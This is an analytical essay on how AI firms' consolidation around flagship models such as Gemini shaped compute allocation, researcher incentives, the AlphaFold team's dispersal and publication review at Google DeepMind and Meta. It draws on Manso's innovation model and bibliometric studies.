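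New methods are harder to judge because some of them help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a neural network at a time, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a run of 10^20 calculations, but four times as efficient at 10^25. Other methods might even make things worse in a small test. A leader who saw only the small test's results would have little reason to fund a larger test.

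The transformer shows how large this effect can be. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, an earlier design, to find how much more compute the LSTM would need to do equally well. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the LSTM would need about 6 times as much at 10^15 calculations and 28 times as much at 10^17, and extending the trend gives about 91 times as much at the scale Google used in 2017.

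Small experiments would therefore have badly understated the transformer's advantage, but leaders relying on them would still have picked it. Even a test using 10^15 calculations, which an H100 running at full speed can do in about a second, would have shown a sixfold advantage. Leaders would have had more trouble judging a method that showed a 10% improvement in the same test, since many useless ideas also appear to help slightly.

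Researchers disagree about how much recent progress came from methods like these. Gundlach's team tested six smaller improvements separately. A critic argues in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that the team left out many newer techniques used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including better ways to divide work among parts of a network and keep training stable. If the critic is right, progress has depended on many separate ideas more than the tests suggest, and a firm gains more by trying a variety of them.

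How well a test predicts the final model also depends on the gap in compute between them. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, while their largest runs grow only moderately. In another of his invented examples, a year of new methods makes training about three times as efficient at the new model's scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old model's. A test one step below the frontier is then a fairly good guide, but a test that uses a hundred-thousandth of the compute may not be.

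Whoever controls medium-sized runs has a lot of influence. A researcher with a few chips can show that an idea works in a small model, but may need thousands to show that it deserves a place in a large one. John Langford ran into this problem at Microsoft. If the flagship model program is the only source of larger allotments, its leaders can stop an idea just before it would have proved useful.

Firms could avoid this by setting aside some compute that those leaders do not control. OpenAI pledged to do so in 2023, promising a safety team 20% of the compute it had secured. A smaller share would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025. One percent of that is about 16,000, as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The harder part would be keeping those chips set aside when a final run falls behind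 schedule and its leaders want them back.

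## How researchers are reassigned and judged

A project will probably stop if its best engineers join another team and those who remain learn that the work no longer helps their careers, even if no one bans it. The group that built AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's most celebrated scientific project, gradually broke up in this way, and the public learned of it only in July 2026.

### Goals, task forces and promotions

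In a flagship model program, leaders set goals for the main model and divide them among teams. A researcher on a team assigned to improve Gemini's coding may have plenty of freedom over how to do it. But the team spends time on a more basic question, such as why neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, only if the answer might help soon. People can work on other questions in their spare time, but an engineer who works 60 hours a week has little of it.

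Companies can reassign people faster by forming temporary task forces than by changing goals. In 2026 Google assembled a "Code Strike" team to improve its models' coding. DeepMind had once used a strike team for AlphaGo, but Google wanted this one to catch up with a competitor. According to Android Authority, Google formed the team because its engineers thought Anthropic's Claude Code was better than similar Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sergey Brin both contributed. In a leaked memo, Brin told staff that Google had to "turn our models into primary developers".

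It is easy for a scientist to agree to join a task force for a few months, because doing so doesn't mean formally giving up a project. But The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Google soon gave the short-term group a formal structure and extended its work to tasks such as creating presentations. A temporary assignment could therefore become a new job for someone who had expected to return to biology.

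Researchers also have good reasons to volunteer for flagship model work. It comes with chips and a founder's attention, and it shows results within months. An ambitious researcher might prefer it even if their old project kept its whole budget.

Promotions can also draw researchers toward flagship models. Google Brain's researchers once needed recognition from outside the company to advance, so a well-received paper on smell could help a career even if no product used it. There is little public information on how Google DeepMind promotes researchers now. If it mainly rewards contributions to Gemini, Gemini's leaders will decide who deserves credit, because outsiders can't see who improved the model. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, a former engineer told Nolan (2026) that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they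 were asked to build products for Google."

### Manso's model of judging new work

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how an employer should reward people if it wants them to try things that will probably fail at first. The model has two periods, and in each a worker can use a familiar method with known odds of success, try a new method with unknown odds, or do nothing. The employer sees only whether the worker succeeded.

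Suppose, using invented numbers, that a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being useless. If it is good, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is useless, it never works. Its chance of success in the first year is therefore only 40%. But the researcher learns from the attempt, and can keep the new method if it works or go back to the familiar one if it fails.

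A researcher who uses the familiar method for two years can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success. One who starts with the new method can expect

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes.

So trying the new method is only just worthwhile. With a third year to use what the researcher learned, its advantage grows, to 1.64 against 1.5. Longer horizons favor exploration because they leave more time to use a discovery.

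Now suppose the firm removes anyone who fails in the first year. The familiar method gives the researcher 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 expected successes, and the new method gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will now choose the familiar method, so the firm has discouraged exploration by treating everyone's failures alike.

To encourage exploration, the firm has to look at the order of successes and failures as well as their number. In the example, the two approaches produce these patterns:

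| Result in year one, then year two | Familiar method both years | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 32% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 8% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |

Manso found that under the best contract for encouraging exploration, someone who succeeds early and then fails can earn less than someone who fails first and succeeds later, or even someone who fails twice. This is because an early success followed by a failure is about three times as likely from someone who played safe as from someone who explored. The contract gives its largest rewards for long-term success.

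The employer can't simply be lenient about failure, because a worker who does nothing also fails. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also pushes people toward familiar methods, and which effect matters more depends on the case. Manso found that people exploring new methods need prompt feedback so that they know when to change course. DeepMind's former practice of reviewing projects every two months was therefore compatible with long-term research, provided that a bad review didn't end the project.

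Researchers also have to believe that the firm will keep its promise to tolerate failure, which is difficult when it reorganizes often. In the three months after Joelle Pineau announced her resignation, FAIR got a new head and then came under Alexandr Wang, and nobody could be sure that the new bosses would honor what Pineau had said. Manso cites research by Amit Seru that found managers in conglomerates were more reluctant to back novel projects because headquarters might take away their resources after a failure.

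Employees may avoid risks even when they are explicitly told that failure is acceptable. Bank of America turned 25 branches into test sites for new services, paid for the experiments from a central fund, and told the team to expect 30% of the experiments to fail. In the first year only 10% did. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win acceptance inside the bank and feared that too many failures would hurt their chances. Scientists at an AI lab might be similarly cautious if they are told to take risks while executives celebrate each rise in Gemini's ranking.

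Manso's model doesn't fit a research lab perfectly, because a good research manager can often see what people are trying and doesn't have to infer it from results. Manso allows for this, and concludes that an employer who can see the work better should rely less on outcomes. Judging researchers this way requires managers who understand the research and have time to follow it. A scientist reassigned to a new team each year is less likely to have such a manager.

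### A test on life scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, mostly funds specific projects for a few years at a time. Applicants must say in advance what they will do, and a project that fails may not be renewed.

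The three economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, they gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices to make the comparison fairer. They then measured how each person's output changed after the appointment date.

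Judging by the comparison, HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited earlier work, and they moved into newer subjects. If HHMI had only chosen better scientists, one would expect more hits and fewer flops. The increase in both suggests that the scientists were taking larger risks.

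HHMI's scientists ran their own laboratories, whereas a researcher at Google shares chips with thousands of colleagues. HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and the study could not fully separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of its patience. But a controlled experiment by Ederer and Manso, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, found a similar result without any difference in prestige. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand, where they could keep familiar settings or try new ones. People whose pay depended only on later profits innovated more and performed better than those on a fixed wage or a steady share of profits.

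This evidence supports giving exploratory researchers several years and forgiving early failures, but it doesn't support extending those terms to every researcher at an AI firm. In Manso's model, ordinary pay for performance is the better incentive for someone making a known training method run faster. Consolidation becomes a problem when a firm judges both kinds of work by the standard that suits the flagship model.

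### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists need to know those shapes to understand what proteins do. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence in minutes or hours.

DeepMind gave AlphaFold the patience that Manso recommends. Hassabis let John Jumper lead the team six months after Jumper finished his doctorate. An early version won an international prediction contest in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough to replace much laboratory work, and the team largely rebuilt it. AlphaFold2 won the next contest, in 2020, by a wide margin, and Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

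On July 29, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. The newspaper relied on an analysis of job moves and people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Google DeepMind confirmed the moves. A spokesperson later said many had happened more than a year earlier, so the team was probably already dispersing before Google's coding emergency of 2026.

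Some of the researchers went to projects built around Gemini. Others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or transferred to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* lists these destinations but not how many people went to each, so the share who moved to Gemini is unclear.

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science team, said that for nine years it had concentrated on grand challenges, with "a concrete goal every project is focused on". He added that "the strategy has evolved". The lab was now also building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. The Decoder concluded that the lab was abandoning its old approach. Kohli didn't go that far, and an enzyme or fusion project can still have a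 concrete goal.

Jumper's own career shows how the main model draws researchers away from other work. After winning the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he kept studying proteins, including how they bind to each other and to drugs, and became interested in using large language models for science, according to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Early in 2026, he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined Code Strike to help Google catch up in software engineering.

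In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that he was by then a key member of Google's coding effort. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic, which had its own plans in biology.

Jumper has not publicly explained the move. Kahn, who had interviewed him many times, doubted that money was the main reason and suspected he saw a better scientific opportunity. If so, Google lost a leading scientist after putting him on work that seemed more urgent. But Jumper was interested in language models and may have wanted to work on coding. There is no public evidence that anyone forced him to.

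#### A quarter of the authors, or almost half?

The Financial Times found that nearly a quarter of AlphaFold's authors had left. In August, Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, counted 13 of 29, or 45%.

The two counts covered different groups and different kinds of departure. The Financial Times counted full-time Google DeepMind staff who co-wrote the original AlphaFold papers and had left the company entirely. It reported moves to Isomorphic Labs separately. Zeki counted people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper alone who had left DeepMind since it came out in 2021. Its total of 13 may therefore include people who had moved to Isomorphic and still worked for Alphabet.

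Both figures could easily be right. If seven of the 29 had left Alphabet and six had moved to Isomorphic, the first count would include only the seven, or 24%, and the second would include all 13, or 45%. This split is hypothetical because neither count came with a published list of names. The figures may also differ because Zeki compiled its data a few weeks later, during a month when several senior researchers left.

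Thirteen authors left in five years, or about 11% of those remaining each year. That isn't obviously a collapse in an industry where rivals were recruiting aggressively. Most of the authors, including many who stayed, had moved to other subjects, which probably mattered more for the future of protein research at Google DeepMind.

#### Was the work finished?

Two prominent computational biologists were not alarmed by the break-up. John Moult of the University of Maryland, who co-founded the prediction contest, had said in 2020 that AlphaFold "largely solved" the problem. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, he said that DeepMind had picked a task on which it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded, and that once it had, it would naturally ask, "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group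 did some of the earlier work that AlphaFold drew on, said she would have done the same, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

Moult also doubted that the break-up would slow the field. Google DeepMind kept AlphaFold's database and prediction server online. It had released code for AlphaFold3 and let academics use the trained model, and other groups had since built their own versions.

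Their argument is persuasive for the original task. Keeping a famous team together after it has done its job would be a poor use of talented people. Many related problems remain unsolved, as Moult acknowledged. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or what will bind to them. But university groups can now work on many of these problems, and they were much less able to take on the original one.

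Moult's question about the next mission matters more for judging consolidation. DeepMind might once have formed the people leaving AlphaFold into another team dedicated to a single hard problem. Some apparently did join such teams, in fusion and enzyme design. Others joined the effort to build a general "AI scientist", which The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* called "a bigger, vaguer goal than folding a protein". Progress toward a vague goal is harder to judge, and executives may be tempted to measure it by the underlying model's scores.

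DeepMind's leaders chose AlphaFold's goal and staffed the project, much as they had for AlphaGo, so it was also never a good example of researchers choosing their own problems. The team's break-up is evidence about what happens to long-term science with a fixed goal, but weaker evidence about the kind of freedom Google Brain had offered.

### Exploratory work after the merger

After 2023, Google DeepMind continued or began a good deal of research with uncertain commercial use. Much of it relied on Gemini, though in different ways.

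AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, automatic tests score each version, and the system keeps the best ones and repeats the process. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also found a faster version of a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the model's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve can't work without a capable language model, so this line of research depends on the flagship model program.

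Google DeepMind's work on mathematics moved closer to Gemini in about a year. In 2024, the lab tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and together they reached the silver-medal standard. Both already used Gemini, but AlphaProof also relied on the trial-and-error learning behind the lab's game-playing programs. In 2025, a version of Gemini itself reached the gold standard, working in ordinary language. The switch had a sound scientific reason, because Gemini scored higher than the specialized systems had the year before.

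Robotics depends on Gemini too. On November 10, 2026, the lab introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that takes in images and instructions and controls a robot's movements. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that the lab credited Gemini 4 Argon with speeding up the work. The lab tested the robotics model on more than 200 tasks, with success rates from 30% to 100%. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, it packed car parts correctly 96% of the time. Both of the original labs had long been interested in robots, and a better main model seems to have helped with this work.

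A day later Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome 2, which does not appear to depend on Gemini. Most genetic variants linked to disease lie outside genes, where they affect how strongly particular cells use a gene. The model takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and a description of a cell type, and predicts the effect of changing a letter. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained the model on human and mouse cell data and other genetic measurements. At the same precision, it found twice as many of the variants that change gene activity as earlier models did. Kohli, who had said three months earlier that the strategy had evolved, co-wrote the paper.

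Google DeepMind's world models are a mixed case. Genie, introduced in 2024, generates environments that a person or a program can move through. The early versions learned from video and were separate from Gemini. SIMA 2, an agent that acts inside such environments, uses Gemini to reason about what to do. The lab's website still featured both in late 2026.

| Research | Continued or began after the merger | Does it depend on Gemini? |
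|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Began | Yes; Gemini writes the candidate programs |
| Mathematics | Continued | Yes, and more so since 2025 |
| "AI scientist" | Began | Yes |
| Robotics | Continued | Yes |
| World models | Began | Not in Genie's early versions; SIMA 2 does |
| Genomics | Continued | Apparently not |
| Enzyme design and nuclear fusion | Continued | Google DeepMind lists them separately from its Gemini projects |

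### Did exploration shrink or move?

At Google DeepMind, the clearest change was a move toward research built on Gemini. The lab kept doing ambitious science, and Zeki found it was gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science. In an August message to staff, which he and Pichai published, Hassabis said the lab's fundamental and scientific research "continues to lead the world." But Kahn's contacts sensed that science had become a lower priority than in the years just before ChatGPT. Both could be true if, as the lab grew quickly, its scientific work grew more slowly than its work on the main model.

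Some researchers use Gemini in their own research, while others are reassigned to work on Gemini itself. A mathematician who uses the model on a problem of their own choosing is still doing exploratory research, with a better tool than before, but a protein scientist whom the lab moves to coding is working on somebody else's problem. The researchers credited on AlphaFold include people in both situations, and the available figures don't separate them.

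Relying on one model gives the lab's projects more risks in common. A stronger Gemini can improve robotics, mathematics and algorithm design at once, as Argon reportedly did for robots, but a weakness in Gemini can hold all of them back. Researchers may also have trouble forming a team around an idea that language models handle badly. Genomics and Genie are valuable partly because they give the lab other ways to make progress.

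It is harder to tell whether exploration shrank overall. The list above includes only projects successful enough for Google to announce. Small projects that one or two people choose for themselves, such as Google Brain's work on smell, rarely get an announcement when they start and almost never when they stop. They are also the most exposed to the pressures Manso described, because they are likely to fail early and have no prominent leader to defend them. Google DeepMind could have lost many of them while its published record of large scientific projects still looked healthy.

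## What happened to publication

The small projects that may have vanished at Google DeepMind would once have produced papers, so losing them could reduce the number published. That number could also fall if researchers explored as much as before but their employers kept more of the results to themselves. In the years when Google and Meta moved researchers toward their main models, both firms tightened publication review, the internal approval a paper needs before its authors may release it, so a drop in papers doesn't by itself show that researchers explored less.

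### Publication review at Google before the merger

Researchers at Google Brain largely chose their own problems, but they were never entirely free to publish what they found. In a December 2020 email to staff, reprinted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Jeff Dean wrote that Google reviewed every paper intended for readers outside the company and required two weeks to do it. Reviewers from several parts of the company often asked for changes, and they judged some papers unsuitable.

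Dean was defending the rejection of a paper about large language models whose authors included Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. The authors had shared it only a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. But Gebru told colleagues that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before the paper was written, heard nothing useful for two months, and was then ordered to retract it. She also said that nobody would tell her who had written the objections. She left Google during the dispute. She said she had been fired, while Google said she had resigned.

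Google had also added a review for "sensitive topics", which covered dozens of subjects, including China and bias in the company's own services. Reviewers asked for changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light, according to Reuters reporting in Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of one of them, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. The lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations", and required the authors to delete references to Google's technology. Dean admitted the rules were confusing and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, who later led Google Brain, to clarify them. Another executive promised most papers would need no extra vetting.

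Google interfered with papers well before it merged its labs, but in these disputes the reviewers were mostly protecting the company's reputation. They probably had little objection to papers on better ways to build language models, even though such papers could be far more useful to a competitor.

### Products first, papers later

That changed in February 2023, two months before the merger. Dean told researchers to stop sharing their work outside the company for the time being, according to a Washington Post report quoted on Slashdot (2023). Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* explained that, under the new policy, they could release a paper only after Google had used its findings in products. Google was partly reacting to concerns that its published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

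Google Brain was still a separate lab at the time, and Dean had co-founded it, so the merger and DeepMind's managers were not solely responsible for the change. The former Brain researcher who wrote about smell had argued that publishing freely made sense for Google only while it was comfortably ahead. ChatGPT ended that lead, and the new policy followed within three months.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported on publication review at Google DeepMind. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Nolan's later summary of the report, the lab had placed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain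 AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals to publish.

Three of the former scientists said the lab was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that made Gemini look weaker than models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back research showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the lab wanted to avoid appearing hostile. Managers delayed some papers and refused others. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Mora reports that one researcher doubted Google would release the transformer paper now.

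Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It did not deny having changed the rules. People whose papers a company has blocked are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the seven scientists may not have been typical. But their account fits the policy Dean had announced two years earlier. The scientists did not say how many papers the lab held back, which is important for interpreting the counts.

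Carlini gave a similar account under his own name. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), written as he left for Anthropic, he said that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and said his colleagues and immediate managers had supported him. He added that his publication list hid the problem because he had forced his papers through regardless of the rules. He worked on the security of AI models, which can embarrass a company in a way that most research does not, and he had protested against Google's lawyers when Brain was independent. Still, he had dealt with both systems and found the later one worse.

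In 2020, researchers who found a cheaper way to train language models would have given internal reviewers two weeks to read their paper and then, most likely, submitted it to a conference. In 2025, they would have needed more approvals, and could have waited another six months if managers considered the method strategic. By then a competitor might have found the same method. If the paper also showed Gemini doing badly against a rival, it might never have been published.

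An embargo by itself lowers the number of papers a lab publishes for only one year. To use invented numbers, if a lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and starts holding 40 of them for six months, half of those 40 slip into the following year, and the lab publishes only 80 in the first year. In the second year it publishes 100 again, because the papers delayed from the first year replace those that slip into the third. If the count stays low, the lab is blocking papers or its researchers are writing fewer of them.

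The Financial Times account still appears to be the most detailed public description of Google DeepMind's rules. Nolan repeated it in August 2026 without reporting any later change.

### Meta and OpenAI

Meta introduced its additional review of FAIR's papers around September 2025, about a month after Alexandr Wang's memo on the lab's new purpose. Six people familiar with the matter told The Information that some researchers saw the review as a new limit on their freedom to share work. Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute to products and spend less time on outside publication, which can help competitors. The change bothered Yann LeCun so much that he considered resigning as chief scientist.

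A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online's *FAIR*. That may well be true, since a company can add a review and still approve every paper, and no one has publicly named a FAIR paper that the new review stopped. But researchers who expect a slow or unfriendly review may choose safer subjects or not write the paper at all. FAIR had published almost everything in its early years, so even a mild review was a bigger change there than at Google.

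OpenAI had turned against openness earlier. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely. He argued that AI would eventually become so powerful that giving it away would make no sense. His argument was about danger, but it also suited a company whose competitors were studying everything it released. At the time, OpenAI's website listed 161 research papers going back to 2016. Little is publicly known about how the company now decides what to publish.

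### Google's papers after 2023

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), is the study that most directly addresses the effect on Google. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public database, and others came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

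The researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the five companies produced 1,527 papers. Google DeepMind accounted for 969 of them, or 63%, while OpenAI and Meta had 64 each and Anthropic had 62. Meta's count is probably low because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

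Between 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind's output fell more steeply than that of the other institutions, leaving aside Meta. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the lab may have been withholding research for competitive reasons, and that it had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini. Their chart of yearly output cannot separate these explanations, and because it stops at 2024, it cannot show whether the drop lasted more than a year.

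The researchers combined "Google" and "DeepMind" throughout, so the fall was not caused by the merger changing the names on papers. Their figure therefore appears to cover all of Google's papers, including those from Google Research, which stayed outside the merged unit.

Output also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities had no flagship model to protect, and they are unlikely to have lost interest in generative AI in 2024. Gaps in the database's coverage of recent papers could explain a decline at so many places at once. Google's steeper fall suggests that something specific to the company also contributed, but its actual drop may be smaller than the database shows.

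The sample also included only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "generative model". These are the subjects closest to Gemini, where Google had the most reason to keep secrets. The search would have missed most work in fields such as theory or quantum computing. The fall is therefore better evidence that Google became more secretive about language models than that it explored less elsewhere.

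The number of papers also doesn't track the amount of research when projects change size. A hundred researchers working in groups of four might write 25 papers in a year. If a firm assigns all of them to its main model, they may produce a single long report. The count would then fall from 25 to 1, because a paper by four people counts the same as a paper by a hundred. Consolidation would reduce Google's count this way even without an embargo.

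A large fall in the number of papers Google publishes would be a loss to other researchers, whatever the cause. Google's papers in this sample averaged 72 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Google and Meta, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha reported in Sifted. By that measure, the three most influential sources of AI research that year all later went through consolidation and tighter review.

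### Which safety questions companies write about

Strauss and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what safety and reliability research covers. They searched for papers by keyword, used an OpenAI model to check the results, and had the model sort the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. The companies' work increasingly focused on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing models, and most of it studied models before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

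Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for terms linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers matched, compared with 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. They blame commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with catastrophic risk, which leads researchers to study the model itself rather than how people use it. They recommend giving outsiders access to data about AI systems in use.

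The two percentages are close, so most of the neglect seems common to companies and universities. They differ more in particular areas. Universities published 2.3 times as many papers overall, but about six times as many on medical settings and on misinformation. Companies nearly matched them on accuracy, which includes false statements by models and coding errors, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce mistakes that their customers notice.

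These counts depend heavily on the search terms. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a paper on how well a model answers medical questions. The totals also combine all the years from 2020 to early 2025, so they show what companies chose to publish over the period but not whether companies covered fewer risks after 2023. A company may study a harm in its own product without publishing anything about it.

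### Industry's share of conference papers

Conference records go back further and include many more companies. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably.

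The decline therefore began before ChatGPT and before either Google or Meta consolidated its labs around a main model, though those events may have prolonged it. The measure would also be slow to show a change at one company, since it covers the whole industry and includes any paper with at least one company author.

Companies can publish more papers even as their share falls. If a conference grows from 1,000 papers to 3,000 while its industry papers grow from 300 to 600, industry's share falls from 30% to 20%. The five conferences accepted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and Coakley and colleagues found that industry participation was also higher in absolute terms in 2024. Output from universities, or from new researchers in general, may have grown faster.

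The same study found that from 2018 onward, papers with industry authors tended to document their methods, code and data more fully than purely academic ones, which seems to contradict the idea of growing secrecy. The earlier pattern was the reverse, and over the whole period the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped publishing the work closest to their products, leaving papers that are essentially academic research by people with academic habits. If so, a company's average paper could become more open even as the company became more secretive.

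*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured industry funding rather than employment, by looking for companies among the funders acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Researchers rarely acknowledge their own employer as a funder, so this method probably misses many papers written entirely by company staff. The figures therefore reflect corporate support for research in general more than work inside Google Brain or FAIR.

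Gnewuch and Ruas warn that the fall need not mean companies withdrew from research, because they may have released more work through preprint sites or their own channels. Their data also end in 2022, the year before Google merged its labs. The two conference studies show that industry's presence had stopped growing relative to the field by the early 2020s, but neither provides much evidence about the reorganizations themselves.

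### Did company research become narrower?

Companies could publish as many papers as before while concentrating on fewer subjects. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites studies led by Klinger and by Frank that found AI research was concentrating on a limited set of tasks and methods, especially when companies took part.

Houssard analyzed about 9,250 papers with published code, in fields from computer vision to expert systems, an older approach based on hand-written rules. The analysis compared papers by academics, company researchers and mixed teams. Purely academic papers still made up most of the literature and differed considerably from the others. Mixed teams resembled company researchers in the questions they asked and how they worked, and they were also more successful.

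That could mean that companies pull their academic partners toward industry's questions, or equally that companies partner with academics who already work on those questions. Houssard compared groups of papers, but telling these explanations apart would require following the same academics before and after they began collaborating.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers, and that they cited newer work than papers without funding did. This pattern would appear if researchers were all following the latest technique, but it would also appear in any fast-moving subject, where the relevant papers are new and often come from the same few companies.

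All of this makes it harder to blame consolidation for narrow research. The studies by Klinger and Frank appeared before 2023, so company research was apparently already narrower than university research when researchers there had a great deal of freedom to choose their problems. Many of them still chose deep learning because it was working, they had the chips for it, and their colleagues were excited about it.

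Measures of topics also don't distinguish research that scientists chose from research that managers assigned. A paper on language models falls into the same category either way, and only a study that followed individual researchers could tell the two apart.

### Separating secrecy from less exploration

Comparing papers by subject could help show whether Google published fewer of them mainly because of secrecy or also because it explored less. Google has strong reasons to hide a better way of training Gemini, but much weaker ones to hide a better way of forecasting the weather. If secrecy explains most of the decline, Google should have published fewer papers on language models but about as many in fields far from its main product. If it also explored less, papers in those fields should have declined too.

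The evidence so far is only anecdotal. When the Financial Times story appeared, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a startup that makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Yet in September 2026 Google DeepMind announced a map of the predicted effects of every possible single-letter change in human DNA, along with a new weather model. This fits the view that the lab mostly guards work related to Gemini. But these announcements don't show how many papers the lab publishes, and a company is most likely to keep and publicize its large, well-known projects.

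The firms' own records would be far more informative. For each year and subject, an outsider would want to know how many papers researchers sent to internal review, how many the reviewers approved, and how long approval took. The likely explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Papers sent to internal review | Share approved | Published papers on subjects far from the main model |
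|---|---|---|---|
| The firm hides more of its research | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| The firm does less exploratory research | Fall, mainly on subjects far from the main model | Steady | Fall |
| Researchers stop writing papers they expect reviewers to block | Fall, mainly on subjects close to the main model | Steady | Steady |

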